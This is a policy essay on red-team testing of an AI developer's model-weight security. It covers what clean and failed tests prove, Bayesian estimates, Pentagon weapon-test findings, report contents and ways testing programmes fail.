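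Developers should normally pay for their own repairs. If the government paid, a company could save money by leaving faults for the testers to find. An exception would be reasonable for SL5 data centres, which Nevo wants the government to own.

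## How to read the result of a test

Alder's directors can conclude more from a failed test than from a passed one. If the testers copy the dummy file that stands in for Birch's weights, they have proved that a weakness exists. If they can't, Alder knows only that this team couldn't do it with the time and access it had.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that being secure means avoiding certain events in the future, and nobody can observe that something will never happen. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years neither prove that the password is safe nor refute the rule that passwords should be longer, because the password could still be stolen.

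A developer can avoid part of this problem by making narrower claims. Alder cannot test whether Birch's weights are safe, but it can test whether 20 people with an engineer's account can copy a two-terabyte file within three months. However, as Herley points out, a real attacker may do something that the narrower claim does not cover.

### What a clean test is worth

Here, a "usable path" means any chain of weaknesses that a given class of attacker could follow to the weights. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance, before any test, that Alder has a usable path, and that a single test has a 50 percent chance of finding one if it exists.

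Of 100 developers in Alder's position, 80 would have a usable path and 20 would not. The testers would find the path at 40 of the 80 and miss it at the other 40. Sixty developers would therefore get a clean result, and 40 of those 60 would have a path. One clean test lowers the chance that Alder has a usable path from 80 percent to about 67 percent.

More clean tests further lower the chance that a path exists. If p is the chance of a path before testing and d is the chance that one test finds an existing path, the chance that a path exists after n clean, independent tests is p(1 − d)^n / [p(1 − d)^n + 1 − p]. After four clean tests, it is 20 percent.

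Both starting figures are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If the chance of a path was 95 percent at the start, one clean test lowers it only to 90 percent. If the testers had a 20 percent chance of finding a path, rather than 50 percent, one clean test lowers the original 80 percent only to 76 percent.

The formula also assumes that missing a path in one test does not make the next test more likely to miss it. This is rarely true when the same team comes back. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review of tests on American weapons, found that testers with little time look for the easiest or most effective way in and miss other flaws. A returning team brings the same tools and habits, so it will probably miss many of the same paths.

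Suppose a quarter of usable paths depend on methods the team has never heard of, and the team has a two-in-three chance of finding any other path each time it tries. Its chance of success on the first test is still 50 percent, but later tests add much less.

| Clean tests in a row | Chance of a usable path, independent tests | Chance of a usable path, same team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
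| 2 | 50% | 57% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 4 | 20% | 51% |

Even a hundred clean tests by this team would not bring the chance below 50 percent. Alder should therefore change teams and starting points between tests, although the original team is the best one to check that a repair works.

Using two teams also lets Alder estimate how many faults both missed. If one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's faults. Its 10 faults are then probably about half of the total, which would be 20. Together the teams have found 16, so by this estimate they missed about four. The number they missed is likely to be higher, because both teams will tend to miss the faults that are harder to find.

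No affordable number of tests can certify that an attack is unlikely to work. To show with 95 percent confidence that an OC4 attack has less than a 5 percent chance of success, Alder would need to withstand 59 independent tests in a row. At $30 million for each full OC4 attack, the tests would cost about $1.8 billion. Even a 5 percent chance is not very reassuring, since RAND warns that its estimates are for single operations and that repeated attempts raise the odds. Twenty independent attacks with a 5 percent chance each would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

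### Why nobody can show a pass at SL5

Specialists do not agree on which defences would work at the highest security levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Experts disagreed most about the measures that would most disrupt ordinary work. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on how much data can leave a system, which are part of Alder's second layer. Some considered these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would harm that work.

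A test that finds nothing would not settle whether an SL5 developer is secure against an OC5 attacker. Suppose an optimist puts the chance that such an attacker has a usable path at 10 percent, and a pessimist puts it at 99 percent. No commercial team can fully imitate OC5, so suppose also that the testers have a 10 percent chance of finding a path if one exists. If they find nothing, the optimist's estimate falls to about 9 percent and the pessimist's stays at about 99 percent.

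A successful attack would be far more informative than a failed one. If an OC3 team copied the dummy file, Alder could not claim SL3, SL4 or SL5. A test can therefore disprove a claim to SL5 but cannot confirm it. A developer should report who attacked, for how long, with what access and what they failed to do, rather than say it "passed at SL5".

Better evidence for SL5 would have to come partly from the system's design. RAND's measures for that level include formal verification of key hardware, which means proving mathematically that a component behaves as specified. But as Herley notes, every such proof assumes limits on what an attacker can do, and the experts disagree about those limits.

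### What testers found in American weapons

The Pentagon has tested many more systems than any AI programme could, so its record shows what to expect. GAO examined cybersecurity tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017 and found that nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that could have prevented a weapon from carrying out its mission.

The testers mostly used simple methods. A team of two got into one system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several found software that still had its default password, which they looked up online. One team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data, half of what Alder thinks a thief would need to make use of Birch.

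Operators often failed to notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". In one system the intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so operators had come to ignore it. When testers rebooted another system, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

Earlier assessments had already found many of the flaws. In one case the programme had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had worked out a solution, but it had not been put in place because of a contractor's error. In another test the team exploited 10 previously identified flaws.

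GAO warns that its examples are specific to individual systems, and programmes could still fix flaws before the weapons entered service. A weapon is also very different from an AI company's research network. The ease of the break-ins may therefore be weak evidence about the security of OpenAI or Anthropic, which employ many skilled security staff. The failure to repair known flaws is more relevant, because it has little to do with technology and resembles what a former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris.

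Later evidence is mixed. *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) reported that red teams were finding the Pentagon's networks harder to enter, but that the Pentagon's test office did not think defences were improving faster than potential attackers. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated six of 12 systems (50 percent) as survivable, compared with 30 percent over the previous nine years. The other six fell short mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend, and the rating also covers other threats, such as missiles.

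Fixing the flaws that red teams find is still a problem. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) lists four recommendations as open from a 2020 audit of how commands had responded to red-team findings. One is for US Southern Command to rank its unrepaired vulnerabilities by risk, deal with the most serious at once and set a schedule for any it cannot fix immediately. An open recommendation does not prove that the original flaws remain.

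### What a useful report records

Suppose 20 testers attack Alder for three months, starting with control of its login server. A useful report would include entries like these.

| Item | Entry in Alder's report |
|---|---|
| Conditions | 20 testers, three months, control of the login server; the landlord's own network off limits |
| Layers breached | The certified services on day 9; the data cap and disk encryption held |
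| Assets reached | The dummy file; 300 megabytes copied out, below the 500-megabyte cap |
| Detection | Alarm on day 12; an analyst read it on day 19; staff blocked the testers on day 33 |
| Repairs | Six faults found, five repaired, four passed a retest |
| Failed attempts | Each method tried, and how far it got |

The detection entry needs three dates because an alarm is useless unless someone reads it and acts on it. GAO found cases in which software recorded the testers' activity but nobody looked at the logs. In another case, operators noticed the testers and tried to block them, but the testers easily got around the block. At Alder, the testers had 24 days between breaching the first layer and losing access, the figure its security staff should try to reduce.

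The time the testers needed to get in is less useful. If they got in fast, the defence is poor, but it is not necessarily good if they took longer. A Pentagon test official told GAO that an attacker willing to spend months or years on a target will hardly care whether a password takes hours or days to break.

The report should also explain what the faults mean for the company. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted a Pentagon official who said that his department published analyses of weapon systems but that military commands did not really understand the effect on their missions. Alder's directors could likewise read a list of software flaws without understanding the effect on the company. They need to know, for example, that anyone with an engineer's login could copy part of Birch and not be stopped for more than three weeks.

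An independent reviewer should grade the quality of the test separately from the developer's performance in it. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, does this for weapons. In fiscal 2025 it judged the testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. It can also decline to rate a system when it has too little data, which keeps a poor test that finds nothing from being mistaken for a pass.

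### How a testing programme goes wrong

A **narrow scope** is the easiest failure to spot if the report lists what was excluded from the test. In one weapon test, the testers were not allowed to attack a contractor's corporate network that ran part of the system. Outside events cut another test to 41 hours. DOT&E still lists networks closed to cyber testing among the limitations it found in fiscal 2025. If Alder's reports exclude the same systems year after year, particularly its cloud provider's or its newest research cluster, the company is probably protecting itself from bad news.

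A programme can also shrink because fewer systems enter it. In June 2026 GAO reported that DOT&E staff were concerned that the armed services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. An AI developer could likewise avoid tests by classifying a powerful internal model as an experiment, if the rules covered only products.

**Staff who are warned about a test** leave traces in the company's records. Someone may have closed dozens of unused accounts the week before, or a guard who rarely checks passes may have checked every one. A reviewer can look for these traces by comparing the weeks before the test with an ordinary month. Staff who catch the testers within hours but take weeks to notice other suspicious activity were probably warned. The control teams that banks use are meant to prevent news of a test from leaking to staff.

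**Testers weaker than claimed** are harder to recognise, because a weak team and a strong defence both produce a clean report. The military has struggled with this for years. MeriTalk quoted the Pentagon's test office on a gap between military red teams and advanced attackers, which the shortage of military testers makes harder to close.

Suppose four independent teams report clean tests of Alder, and all make this error. Each claims a 50 percent chance of finding a usable path if one exists, but the real chance is 20 percent. A reader who trusts their claims will believe that the chance of a usable path has fallen to 20 percent, when it is actually 62 percent.

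One way to check a red team is to plant a few harmless faults of varying difficulty and count how many the testers find. Another is to set standards for the teams. ExecutiveGov describes a Defense Department instruction that sets out ways to validate red teams' qualifications and skills. But three of the inspector general's open recommendations concern the number and staffing of red teams, their training standards and their basic tools, so even the Pentagon may not have finished this work.

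**Findings that nobody is assigned to fix** reappear in the next report. GAO's example of 19 uncorrected flaws is extreme, but a reviewer can check for the problem at any company by asking who is responsible for each repair, when it is due and whether it passed a retest. A fault marked "fixed" without a retest should still count as open. The share of serious faults whose repairs pass a retest on time is a better measure of a programme than the number of faults it finds, which may rise simply because the testers have improved.

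The last failure is a **clean result used as publicity**. A developer announces that it has "passed a nation-state red team" without disclosing the team's size, its starting access, the length of the test or the systems left out. Customers can learn almost nothing from such an announcement, even if it is true. It also goes out of date. Alder may have changed its network, hired 100 people and moved to a new data centre since the testers left, while attackers have found new methods.

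### Do the tests give false assurance?

Some people may object that a state-grade test could make a developer less safe. After a clean result, directors might cut the security budget, officials might relax their supervision, and customers might trust the company with more sensitive work. If they treat that result as proof of safety when there is still a 67 percent chance of a usable path, they may take risks they would have avoided without the test.

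GAO's review gives this objection only limited support. It found false confidence among the officials running weapon programmes, but some of them had never had their systems tested and based their confidence on lists of the controls they had installed. Others had received bad results and dismissed them as unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than a real attacker would. Staff from the test organisations and the NSA rejected this complaint, saying that real attackers do not face the testers' limits on time and money and that the extra access partly made up for this.

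These officials were overconfident even without clean tests, so cancelling the tests would not have made them more careful. But their reaction suggests that a developer may accept good results and dispute bad ones. Alder should therefore agree in writing, before the test, that the starting access is realistic.

The main reply to the objection is that the tests are worth running for the faults they find. In the example above, there is an 80 percent chance that a usable path exists and a 50 percent chance that the testers find it if it does, so a test has a 40 percent chance of finding one. At $1.5 million for a test with insider access, each path found costs an average of $3.75 million. That is a reasonable price for closing a route by which someone could steal a frontier model, which costs far more than that to train.

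*Guarantees in Security* (2024) makes this argument more generally. It draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, who held that scientific theories and even mathematical theorems improve when people find counterexamples to them, and argues that claims about security should improve in the same way. A red team that gets in has found a counterexample, and the developer can then correct both its defences and its beliefs about them.

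Even teams much less capable than a state can find important faults. DOT&E reported that relatively simple radio attacks caused critical disruptions to military missions in fiscal 2023. The case for using such teams is weaker for OC5 attackers, because a team that cannot imitate them will miss many of the most important faults. Finding faults also only helps if the developer fixes them.

The objection is strongest when the developer gets something for a clean result, such as permission to release a model or a government contract. The developer then has a reason to want a weak team and a narrow scope, and the officials who granted the reward have a reason to defend the result. A better rule would reward the developer for taking the test and fixing the weaknesses found. The purchasing clause suggested earlier for Congress does this, since Alder would not lose sales just because the team broke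 in.
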